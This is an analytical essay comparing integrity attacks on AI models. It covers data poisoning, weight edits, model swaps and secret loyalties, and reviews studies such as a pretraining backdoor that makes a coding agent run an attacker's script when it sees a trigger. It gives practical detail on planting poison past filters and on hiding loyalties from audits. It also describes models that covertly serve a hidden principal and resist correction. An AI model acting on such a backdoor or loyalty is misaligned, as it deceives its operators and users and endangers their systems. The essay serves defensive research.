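# Data poisoning, weight tampering and other attacks on the integrity of AI models: how they compare and how developers can rank them

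## What model integrity means and where it can be attacked

The AI model behind a chatbot or coding assistant is a large file of numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does with any input. A model has integrity when no one has made secret or unauthorised changes to its weights, its training data or the systems that train and run it. In an integrity attack, someone alters the model, or what it is made from, so that it works worse or serves a party other than its owner and users.

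The term "integrity" comes from information security, which aims to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply this division to AI in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Confidentiality means keeping weights, training data and algorithms secret, and is typically breached by the theft of weights. Availability means that the system runs when people need it, and is typically breached by a flood of traffic that takes a data centre offline. They argue that market incentives already protect availability, since outages cost money, and that confidentiality has a framework in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In that report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues catalogued the routes to theft and set out five levels of security. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity.

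Definitions of model integrity vary. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classes some poisoning of data and models as attacks on availability, whereas Banerjee and Aarne treat any attack that degrades a model as a breach of integrity. NIST also includes among integrity violations some attacks that leave the model unchanged, such as instructions hidden in a web page that the model later reads. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) extends the term further, to tampering with the model's answers. The narrower sense, a change to the model itself or to what it is built from, is the relevant one for comparing poisoned data with altered weights.

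Stealing a model's weights and altering them require different access and cause different harm. A thief only needs to read the file. The original model is unchanged, and the harm comes from the copy, which the thief can run without the owner's safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. An attacker who alters a model needs to write to the file, or to influence what someone else writes to it, and the harm reaches everyone who trusts the legitimate version. Encrypted storage and limits on outgoing traffic hinder a thief, but they don't stop the developer's own crawler from collecting a poisoned web page. Policy discussions often group the two attacks together. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered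 most, and a strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first.

### A toy model with a backdoor

A tiny language model that completes weather advice might receive the words "Rain is likely, so take your". It then assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the word that followed in the text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. The loss measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word. If "umbrella" is right and gets a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.8 it is 0.22. Developers track the average loss on held-out sentences, which they keep out of the training data, and periodically save all the weights to disk as a checkpoint. A healthy run produces a series of checkpoints with falling loss.

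Suppose an attacker slips a few sentences into the training text, each containing the word "marigold" and recommending a sunhat for rain. The finished model still recommends an umbrella, except when the request contains "marigold". The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the word that sets it off is its trigger.

This backdoor barely changes the loss. Suppose the developer measures an average loss of 0.22 on 10,000 held-out sentences. If no sentence contains "marigold", the backdoor adds nothing to that average. If one does, and the model gives the right word a probability of only 0.001, the loss on that sentence is 6.91 and the average rises by less than 0.001. Random damage to the weights that lowered the right word's probability from 0.8 to 0.5 everywhere would triple the average. The IAPS ranking, which puts poisoned data above direct changes to the weights, depends heavily on this contrast.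 But a backdoor doesn't have to come from data. Someone with write access to the checkpoint and enough skill could set the weights to produce "sunhat" in the same way, and the average loss would be just as poor at revealing it.

### From collected text to the serving machine

Real models pass through more stages than the toy model, and often through several organisations. Instella-MoE, an open language model, is a useful example because its developers released a checkpoint from each major stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists pre-training, mid-training, extension to longer inputs, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference optimisation (training on choices between answers) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

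The earliest target is the training text, which developers scrape from so many sources that almost anyone who can publish online has some chance of contributing. NIST describes a more deliberate method for datasets published as lists of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Outsiders cannot know whether their text will survive filtering or whether the developer will train on it at all. Insiders have better options, because they can change the stored dataset after collection or, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, replace the filter with a less accurate one.

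Pre-training, the first and largest training run, uses the text to set the model's weights. At this stage an attacker can also target the training code, including its random number generator and third-party libraries, many of which are open source. The people with access are the developer's engineers, anyone who has taken over their accounts, the maintainers of those libraries and, if the developer outsources training, the contractor.

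Post-training consists of the later, smaller runs that shape a model's behaviour. Its data include ideal answers and human judgements of which answer is better. Most of this data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker usually needs an insider. They allow for exceptions, because users who click "thumbs up" and outside vendors may also supply training data. They also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text.

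Checkpoints accumulate in storage throughout both phases. The developers of SwaFlow, a family of research models, saved the full state of training every 20 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). According to *SwaFlow* (2026), they published 386 of these checkpoints, along with code that recomputes the held-out loss from the weights. Anyone can resume training from one of them, which is useful to researchers. This also makes stored checkpoints a target, because if someone alters one and training resumes from it, every later checkpoint descends from the altered one. Storage administrators and training engineers have access, as does any intruder or AI agent that holds their permissions. Outsiders can examine a published lineage, and the developers of Apertus, another open family, put each post-training stage of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) in its own repository for that purpose.

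Engineers then commonly convert the model. They may change the file format or quantise the weights, which means storing each one with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Quantisation changes the stored numbers, so a difference between the converted file and the checkpoint is no longer evidence of tampering. Whoever runs the conversion can alter the model, and with open models that is often a third party.

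At release, the developer puts the weights on its own servers or on a public site for download. An attacker who controls the upload or the server's storage can replace the approved model with a different one (a swap attack). NIST also describes suppliers who offer a malicious model from the start, hoping others will build on it.

Finally, the serving machine loads the weights into memory and combines each user's request with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Deployment engineers and the cloud provider can reach both the weights and the prompt. Under some conditions, an ordinary program on the same machine can too, through an attack called rowhammer, which exploits electrical disturbance between neighbouring cells of a memory chip. NIST describes rowhammer as a way to infer secrets, but the disturbance can also flip stored bits, including bits in the weights,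 which changes the model in memory without changing the file on disk.

### What attackers want, and who they are

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks by purpose. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or slower and more expensive to run. Subversion makes the model act for the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, because benchmarks and performance monitoring should reveal the decline. In a shorter essay on the same subject, however, Banerjee notes that some attacks may hurt performance on real work without lowering benchmark scores, and that even a visible drop may not reveal its source.

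Open bias is among the milder forms of subversion. An openly biased model might, for instance, favour one government's positions whenever politics comes up. Evaluators can find such a consistent slant by asking many political questions, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A triggered backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger arrives. Banerjee notes that a backdoor triggered only by an obscure phrase has no effect where the phrase is absent, and that one that fires often does more damage but is more likely to be found in testing.

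The third form is the secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor (the principal) without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. According to the online essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response in advance, whereas one who plants a loyalty gives the model a goal. The model then works out when and how to serve that goal, which requires some representation of who the principal is and what would help them.

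These categories overlap. In their summary of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales. The first describes when the model acts on its loyalty, from only on a narrow trigger to whenever it finds an opportunity. The second describes what it does, from a single prepared action to whatever it judges useful. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "secret loyalty" for models that scheme on the attacker's behalf without a trigger. They judged that models at the time were not yet capable of this, expected that to change soon, and called it the most severe threat in the long run. Researchers have already built narrow examples that fit Kwon and colleagues' looser definition.

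Banerjee and Aarne put states first among potential attackers because they have the money, knowledge of undisclosed software flaws and a strategic motive, though exposure would harm their diplomatic relations. Insiders have legitimate access, and intelligence services can recruit them. Among insiders, executives worry the two analysts most because they can often override security controls. Terrorist groups would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data. A misaligned AI agent, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could tamper with its successor's training if developers let it work on that training without safeguards. The analysts leave out ordinary criminals because they reason that ransomware and theft are more profitable.

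### Three kinds of check

The simplest way to detect tampering is to check whether a file matches the approved one bit for bit. This identity check relies on a hash, a short string of fixed length that a public algorithm computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good algorithm nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to regional forms of language, gives a hash in its appendix for the exact version of each open model in its experiments, so that others can tell whether they have the same one. NIST likewise recommends that providers of web datasets publish hashes and that downloaders verify them.

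A hash check cannot detect tampering if an intruder replaces both the model and its published hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The person who approves the model signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the signature was made for that hash with that private key. Without the private key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the substitute model.

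Even a perfect identity check shows only that a model matches its reference copy. If the data was poisoned before training, the developer will unknowingly sign the hash of a poisoned model, and every later check will pass. The check also requires a finished file, because weights change at every step of training and there is no stable reference to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne list verification during training as an unsolved problem. One direction they suggest is making training runs exactly repeatable so that an auditor could rerun them. For served models, they recommend regular checks against a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

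A behavioural test runs the model and checks its outputs, benchmark scores or loss. It needs no approved copy of the model, but it does need a trusted set of questions and a trusted record of how a sound model performs on them. The test must also include an input that triggers the fault. For the weather model, that input is a sentence containing "marigold", which the developer has no reason to write. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne think that behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover backdoors or secret loyalties.

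Weight inspection means examining a model's weights, or the patterns of activity they produce inside the model. It depends on knowing what trace the tampering leaves. A block of weights set to zero is easy to recognise. If the inspector has a clean copy of the model, subtracting its weights exposes even a subtle edit, but doesn't show what the edit does. Without a clean copy or knowledge of the edit's form, the inspector has to find something odd among billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Banerjee and Aarne report that such methods often catch backdoors that behavioural tests miss, but warn that attackers can design around them.

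Behavioural tests, weight inspections and the filters that developers run on training data all make mistakes. A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags by mistake. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter with a true positive rate of 99.9% could let through enough poisoned text to backdoor a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough for a backdoor, the attacker would have to plant 287 million, or about 0.0003% of the training text, to get that many past the filter. The 287,000 figure comes from experiments on models hundreds of times smaller, so the calculation is an extrapolation.

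It also assumes that the filter never flags clean text. With a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would discard a trillion clean tokens along with the poison, and only about one discarded token in 3,500 would be poisoned. To find out from the discarded text whether an attack had taken place, a developer would have to read thousands of harmless documents for each poisoned one.

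## The ranking that puts data poisoning first

Banerjee and Aarne write for the US government, which has to decide which attacks on AI models to prepare for first. They rank data poisoning first, as the primary route to both sabotage and subversion, and rate other ways of altering a model as lower priorities "due to their relative ease of detection". The ranking takes up only a few paragraphs of a report mainly about defences and policy, and some of the claims behind it are much better supported than others.

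### The case for putting data first

The argument for ranking data poisoning first starts from the fact that far more people can try to poison pre-training data than can reach a company's internal systems, because developers collect that data from the open web.

There is less evidence that such attempts succeed. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. By their account, this gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor in 2025 that let users bypass its safeguards. Banerjee relies on a different case in an essay published before the report. The developer xAI had trained its model Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, including many of Pliny's jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). A prompt containing little more than Pliny's name could then remove Grok's safeguards. Banerjee calls this an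 accident and says he knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories, which seems to conflict with the account of R1. Still, the Grok case suggests that public text can unintentionally plant a working backdoor in a released model.

There is less evidence that outsiders can shift a model's general outlook. The best-known attempt is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles aimed at AI crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that this material had entered training data and changed how models behave. In a preliminary study that he cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the researchers attributed those answers mostly to chatbots finding little reliable coverage of the topic.

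Banerjee and Aarne point to their calculation about imperfect filters for pre-training data, but they rely more on judgement for post-training data. They expect a higher success rate there because an insider can read the developer's filter and write poisoned examples to get past it, but they give no measurements. They also suspect that developers vet this data less carefully, though they have no figures for this. They do cite experimental evidence that poisoned examples can be hard to recognise. In one study, an AI judge failed to filter them out even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

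They then give two examples of direct changes to the weights. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, and weight noising adds random numbers to them. They reason that the zeros reveal pruning, while noise causes a sharp rise in the loss, which should stand out against the values logged for earlier checkpoints. Their reasoning about how the attacks work is sensible, but they cite no experiment in which anyone tried to detect either one.

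Banerjee and Aarne do not extend this dismissal to swap attacks that use a separately trained, poisoned model. They say these attacks concern them, and they propose signed checkpoints as the most promising defence. They also consider it quite plausible that someone would slip bugs or inefficiencies into training infrastructure to slow a rival's progress, especially in an intense race between the United States and China. The ranking omits infrastructure attacks because they were outside the scope of the report, not because they were rated low.

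### From two crude attacks to every change in the weights

Pruning and noise make a model worse and do little else. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms they are sabotage, and they are no use to an attacker who wants a model to write insecure code for one particular customer. Yet the two analysts offer them as examples of direct weight modification in general, and rank that whole category below data poisoning.

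The loss is a good detector of noise because noise too weak to move the loss probably does little harm. A targeted edit can be harmful and still, like the "marigold" backdoor, leave the average loss almost unchanged, and it need not leave a block of zeros behind. Extending the claim from noise and pruning to all weight changes would require showing that any edit useful to an attacker either raises the loss or leaves a recognisable pattern, and the report contains no argument for this.

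Its treatment of swaps suggests the opposite. A swap may change every weight, but the substitute is a properly trained model, so it needn't contain suspicious zeros, and its loss can be as low as the original's. If a complete replacement can pass both of the checks that expose pruning and noise, a skilful change to a small fraction of the weights might pass them too. A swap differs from an edit only in how many weights the attacker changes and how the attacker gets the new values.

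The comparison is also uneven, because Banerjee and Aarne judge data poisoning largely by its subtlest forms and weight tampering by its crudest. They accept that some poisoning is easier to catch, including post-training examples with the trigger in plain text and the rudimentary attacks they expect from terrorist groups. If that kind of poisoning were compared with a carefully targeted weight edit, the order might well reverse.

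A hash comparison would better support the claim that detection is easy. But it would catch a swap as easily as an edit, and the two analysts still worry about swaps, presumably because they doubt that developers run the check reliably. Hashes don't help during training, so the developer again has to rely on the loss.

That check depends on reliable records. Suppose a developer logs a loss of 2.30, 2.29 and 2.28 for three successive checkpoints, and an intruder then adds noise to the third file. The log still reads 2.28, and no one will notice the damage until someone loads the file and measures the loss again, or resumes training from it. Even then, the developer can trust the result only if the intruder hasn't changed the log, the held-out text or the program that computes the loss. An insider with write access to the checkpoints may also have write access to those, and could make the program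 report 2.28 for the damaged file.

Developers also have to run the checks that would reveal an attack. In his essay, Banerjee makes the same case against pruning and noise in almost the same words, but he adds that he wouldn't be surprised if developers were "moving so fast that they skip these checks". The report's version of the argument leaves out this caveat, which matters a good deal because a ranking based on how easily developers could detect an attack may differ from one based on how often they would actually detect it.

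Developers could run a comparable check for data poisoning, but they may never do so. Banerjee suggests that a company could feed its whole training dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, provided it could guarantee that nobody had tampered with the stored data. Any trigger in the data would then set off its backdoor, revealing both. He doubts that companies would do this by default, because it would be expensive and such guarantees are hard to obtain. The developer might also need to know what misbehaviour to look for, although Banerjee thinks that only a few kinds are dangerous enough to matter. This method would detect poisoned data more easily than weight tampering, because it would miss a backdoor edited into the weights with a trigger that never appeared in the data.

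### Banerjee's other rankings

Banerjee, a former security engineer according to his profile at the research training programme MATS, has ranked these threats differently elsewhere. Much of the difference comes from his asking different questions.

In a 2025 post he considered only secret loyalties and rated how plausible each way of instilling one was, acknowledging that the ratings were intuitions. Automated AI research agents were the only route he rated "very high". He gave "high" to a hidden message in the system prompt and to tampering with the written principles that guide an AI grader during post-training. He rated fine-tuning a model on backdoored examples "medium", and poisoning pre-training data, which the later report ranks first, "low".

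He had several reasons for the low rating. In a published experiment, researchers had taught a model a simple backdoor with about 10 million tokens, which is 0.0001% of a training set of 10 trillion. A sophisticated loyalty might need a hundred times as much, or 0.01%, and a developer might notice that. He also thought that a model in pre-training would be too limited to learn a complicated loyalty, and that later training might remove what it had learned. Banerjee and Aarne retain part of this doubt in a footnote, where they say it is unclear whether pre-training poison can instil a sophisticated loyalty at all. Pre-training poison therefore belongs at the top of their list because outsiders can attempt it and it can plant simple backdoors, but the case for ranking it first is much weaker for sophisticated loyalties, the harm they consider most severe.

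The research agents were rated so highly because nobody can list in advance what they might invent. An attacker could tell an agent to look for new ways to hide a loyalty and test each one against the company's own audits until one passed, under the cover of legitimate security research. But an agent is a means of attack, and it would still have to change the data, the weights or the code. Banerjee's worry about agents therefore doesn't determine how to rank those three targets.

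Swaps moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 Banerjee thought that overwriting the stored weights of a company's main model would be difficult and likely to be caught. He guessed that an attacker would find it easier to build a real improvement into the compromised model and persuade colleagues to adopt it. In the later essay, Banerjee still says that protecting training data matters most, but he gives a separate warning about swaps. Even if a company protected its data perfectly, someone with access to its deployment systems could load a model trained elsewhere, which would make every data-level defence irrelevant. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also lists protection against swaps first among the security measures that AI companies would take under its "Plan A", the best-secured of three scenarios.

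By May 2026, timing had become part of the argument. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) describes an attacker who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The loyalty then has to survive three months of legitimate training, so the attacker must also teach the model to resist correction. Banerjee concludes that a loyalty inserted at the end of training has the best chance, but notes that developers keep updating their models after release. This reasoning favours late attacks, such as poisoned post-training data, edits to finished weights and swaps, over attacks during pre-training.

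### The defenders' advantages

Banerjee's most optimistic argument, in the same post, is that defenders have structural advantages that make secret loyalties easier to counter than misalignment that arises by accident in training. He doesn't compare one route of attack with another, and he stresses that "easier than misalignment" does not mean easy.

Most of the advantages come from a loyalty having a person or a state behind it. Auditors can test a model for loyalty to particular names, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* puts the number of high-priority candidates at about 25, chiefly leaders of states and AI companies. Including every insider with access to training systems adds another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority candidates. No one could draw up a similar list of goals that a model might acquire by accident. Catching the culprit also helps more than catching one misaligned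 model, because a company can dismiss the person and retrain with more confidence, whereas an accidental fault may recur in the next training run. Banerjee admits that this works less well against state intelligence services, which are hard to expel from a network and hard to prosecute.

He also expects attackers to delegate the technical work to an automated researcher, because most individuals would find it too hard. They would then have to give instructions in close to ordinary language, and a company could look for such requests in its chat logs. His 2025 post describes how an attacker could avoid this by first training a model to understand a coded language and then giving it orders in that language.

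Defenders who know the attack procedure could also run it on a model themselves, study the traces it leaves and search for those traces in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because he is saying only that such traces are possible. The approach applies to edited weights as much as to poisoned data, if the defender can guess the method. Testing a model for loyalty to named beneficiaries can also be done however the loyalty was introduced. These advantages are a reason to worry somewhat less about secret loyalties, but they do little to show whether developers should focus on data or weights first.

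The remaining advantage does depend on the route. Banerjee argues that a single attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading AI company, so models from different companies can check one another's work. He thinks this could fail if one actor got into all of the companies, or if one company pulled so far ahead that no rival model could check its own. He considers the second more likely than not. His reasoning fits insiders and intruders well, since they have to get into each company separately. It fits poisoned web text less well, because developers collect much of the same public material, and a single planted document could end up in several companies' training sets.

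## Poisoned pre-training data: a backdoor planted from outside

Banerjee and Aarne rank pre-training data first mainly because outsiders can reach it. But outsiders can't control post-training, which could erase whatever a model learned from poisoned web pages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor survived post-training and still worked in a finished AI agent. The backdoor led the agent to issue a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's computer.

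### From web text to the user's computer

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used the design of Qwen3, an open model family, and 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. The post-training data was all clean and consisted of example answers, choices between safer and less safe answers, and practice on command-line tasks with automatic scoring. The finished agent turns a plain-English request into a command for the computer to execute.

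The imagined attacker can only add documents to the pre-training text and doesn't know the model's design or the conversation format it will later use. Every poisoned document links a trigger to the same command, which downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The model learns only the address, so the attacker can change the script long after the model's release.

One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Staff at the AI company Anthropic might type such a path during ordinary work, so the attacker would have nothing left to do once the poison was in the training data.

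For each test request, Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the attacker's command. They also reported the success rate for a single response. The table gives both rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs with 0.1% poisoned data.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
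|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting any hit in 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who can wait for one success among many users, but it overstates the risk to one user making one request. The rare string must also have set off the backdoor repeatedly on a few requests and never on most. If every request had a 1.8% chance of setting it off on each try, 32 tries would produce at least one hit on about 44% of requests, not 10.5%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, success ranged from 24% to 84% between training runs.

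The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% partly reflects how Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers. They put the file paths into requests to set up software or machines, and at least some of these asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running one was a natural response. They put the rare string into unrelated jobs, such as searching files, and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything.

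Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on choices between answers, and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The rate had averaged only 30% straight after pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned to hold a conversation. Post-training taught it to respond to requests, which also made the backdoor usable.

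The backdoor did not show up in standard tests. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. On a command-line test, they chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model, and matched the whole command 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%.

The poisoned models rarely issued the attacker's command without a trigger. After post-training, they never issued it in response to 300 standard command-line requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from their test requests, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses. Models trained without poison never issued it. However, Hu and colleagues describe no comparable control for the file-path trigger, such as a setup request that names another company's folder. Their evidence that this backdoor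 stays inactive without its trigger comes from requests that look quite different from the ones that activate it.

### Why stated rules outlasted imitated conversations

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were prose that looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. All the results in the table come from the prose documents. With imitated conversations, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was only 3.2% for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string.

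Their explanation is that an imitated conversation teaches the model a pattern of reply, which post-training can overwrite because it consists largely of example conversations. A statement in prose teaches something more like a belief about what a situation requires. Clean examples show the model how to use its tools, but none of them contradicts the belief, and the model can act on it in a conversational format that never appeared in the poison.

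Hu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. The prose documents also came in 50 writing styles and the conversations in only 20, so variety could explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a developer's filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts in web text would miss the prose documents, which were the more effective poison.

### A fixed number of documents or a fixed share

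Poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million poisoned tokens. An earlier experiment suggested that attackers might need far fewer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 planted a working backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

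That backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it right after pre-training by checking how unpredictable the model's text became. Such a backdoor could make a model useless on chosen topics or web pages, but it doesn't make the model act for the attacker.

If 250 documents are always enough, the amount of text an attacker needs doesn't grow with the training set, as it would if the attack required a fixed share. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in all, which was 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would take 260 million tokens for that model and 100 billion for a model trained on 100 trillion, while 250 documents would total 420,000 tokens in either case. An attack that needs only a fixed number of documents might even become easier as training sets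 grow, since the developer has to collect text from more places.

Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions in its summary that the fixed number may not hold for larger models, or for more harmful backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training. When they trained another model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

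An older study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), tested whether backdoors survive ordinary post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived when poison made up 0.001% of the text, or a million tokens. A backdoor meant to switch off the model's safeguards did not measurably survive even at 0.1%. Its trigger still disrupted the model's answers, often making them incoherent, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

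Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, in single training runs. With 250 documents, the backdoor never fired at any model size, including at the lowest rate tested, 0.00005% of the text. The lowest rate with any effect was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. At that rate, the rare string triggered the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and on 0.07% of single tries. With twenty times as many documents, the 32-try figure was slightly lower, at 0.8%, so chance differences between runs probably matter more than the amount of poison at this level.

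These figures don't directly contradict Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents, because the documents differed in length. Hu and colleagues' reported rates imply about 200 tokens per document, so their 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens. Their 2,500 documents contained about 500,000, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which reliably produced gibberish. With a similar volume of poison, an attacker could reliably make a model produce gibberish but could only very rarely make a finished agent run a command.

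The main experiments can't show whether the more harmful backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data, because Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for all three sizes. If the number is fixed, the 100 million poisoned tokens behind the 92.7% result might be enough for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Otherwise, the attacker would need a thousand times as many.

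The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable and expect frontier models to be at least as exposed. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite after post-training. They tried to make models favour one brand over another, without a trigger. With 0.1% poisoned data, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models. Post-training cut the increase to 7.4 points at 65 million parameters and 2.6 points at 1.3 billion. Their models were mostly smaller than those of Hu and colleagues and the planted behaviour was different, so both trends may be real. Even so, it is unsafe to assume that every kind of poison becomes more effective with scale.

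### Getting the text into the training set

In all of these training experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves. A real outsider has to publish text and hope that it ends up in a training set, a method that Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray".

Graf and colleagues estimated an attacker's chance of getting poison into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in stored copies with poison and ran the copies through the tools that produced an open training set. The step that extracts text from a web page kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and filters for language and quality then kept 5.5% of those. An attempt on a random page therefore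 has about a 0.13% chance of success (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of the failures are on pages without comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300, if the crawler visited them all and the sites didn't block the posts.

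However, the poisoned comments averaged only 38 words, perhaps a thirtieth the length of the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 comments may be far too few. The attack by Hu and colleagues would be harder still, because their prose set held about half a million documents. At a success rate of 0.13%, an outsider would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many into a training set.

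The odds also depend on choices that the attacker can't see. Graf and colleagues found that poisoned online advertisements would fail completely, because the crawler's saved copy of the page never includes the advertisement's text. Some developers use AI to rewrite web text before training on it. In one test, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about brands. A developer could block the whole route by stripping comments from pages before training. The estimate of 0.13% comes from one open set of filters, and a leading company's private filters could be much stricter or looser.

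Access to a source that is reliably included in the training data may therefore matter more than the number of poisoned documents. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer. It also argues that the order of events favours the defender, since the attacker has to plant the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

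### What a filter adds to the attacker's costs

In Banerjee and Aarne's example, a filter that removes 99.9% of poison forces the attacker to plant 287 million tokens instead of 287,000. If the filter removed only 99%, 29 million would be enough. The 287,000 figure is based on the result of Souly and colleagues, taken as 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each. The training set has 100 trillion tokens, the amount a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters would need at 20 tokens per parameter.

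Souly and colleagues report 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the 287 million to 420 million. This makes little difference to the argument. The extrapolation to a model almost 400 times larger than any they tested matters more. If the attacker instead needed even 0.001% of the text, a billion tokens would have to pass the filter, so the attacker would have to plant a trillion.

The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the filter, but real filters tend to miss particular kinds of text. An attacker who found one of those kinds could get nearly everything through, and would need to plant little more than the original 287,000 tokens. This is plausible where developers publish their filtering tools, because an outsider can test documents against them. If the filter recognised everything the attacker wrote, planting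 more of the same text wouldn't help. The 99.9% figure would not apply to poison that filters cannot recognise at all, which researchers have demonstrated mainly in post-training data.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that their assumption of no false positives is unrealistic. With a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would remove a trillion clean tokens. To avoid that loss, a developer would probably make the filter less strict, and it would then catch less than 99.9% of the poison. If it caught 90%, for example, the attacker would need to plant only 2.9 million tokens.

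Even when the 99.9% filter fails to stop the backdoor, it multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand. The planted text is a tiny share of the training set, but the effort of placing it matters more to an outsider. The 287 million tokens amount to about 250,000 documents. If each attempt had the 0.13% chance of success that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, the attacker would have to try about 190 million pages, compared with 190,000 without the filter. That could stop a lone attacker who relies on comments, though not necessarily a state that runs its own websites or an insider who can add documents directly.

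### The reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1

The case of DeepSeek R1 is Banerjee and Aarne's main evidence that outsiders have already planted such a backdoor in a released model. They cite *Poison in the Pipeline*, a February 2025 blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator. Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. According to the post, R1 dropped its safeguards when a user asked it to follow Pliny's example, even without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned this from the repository during training.

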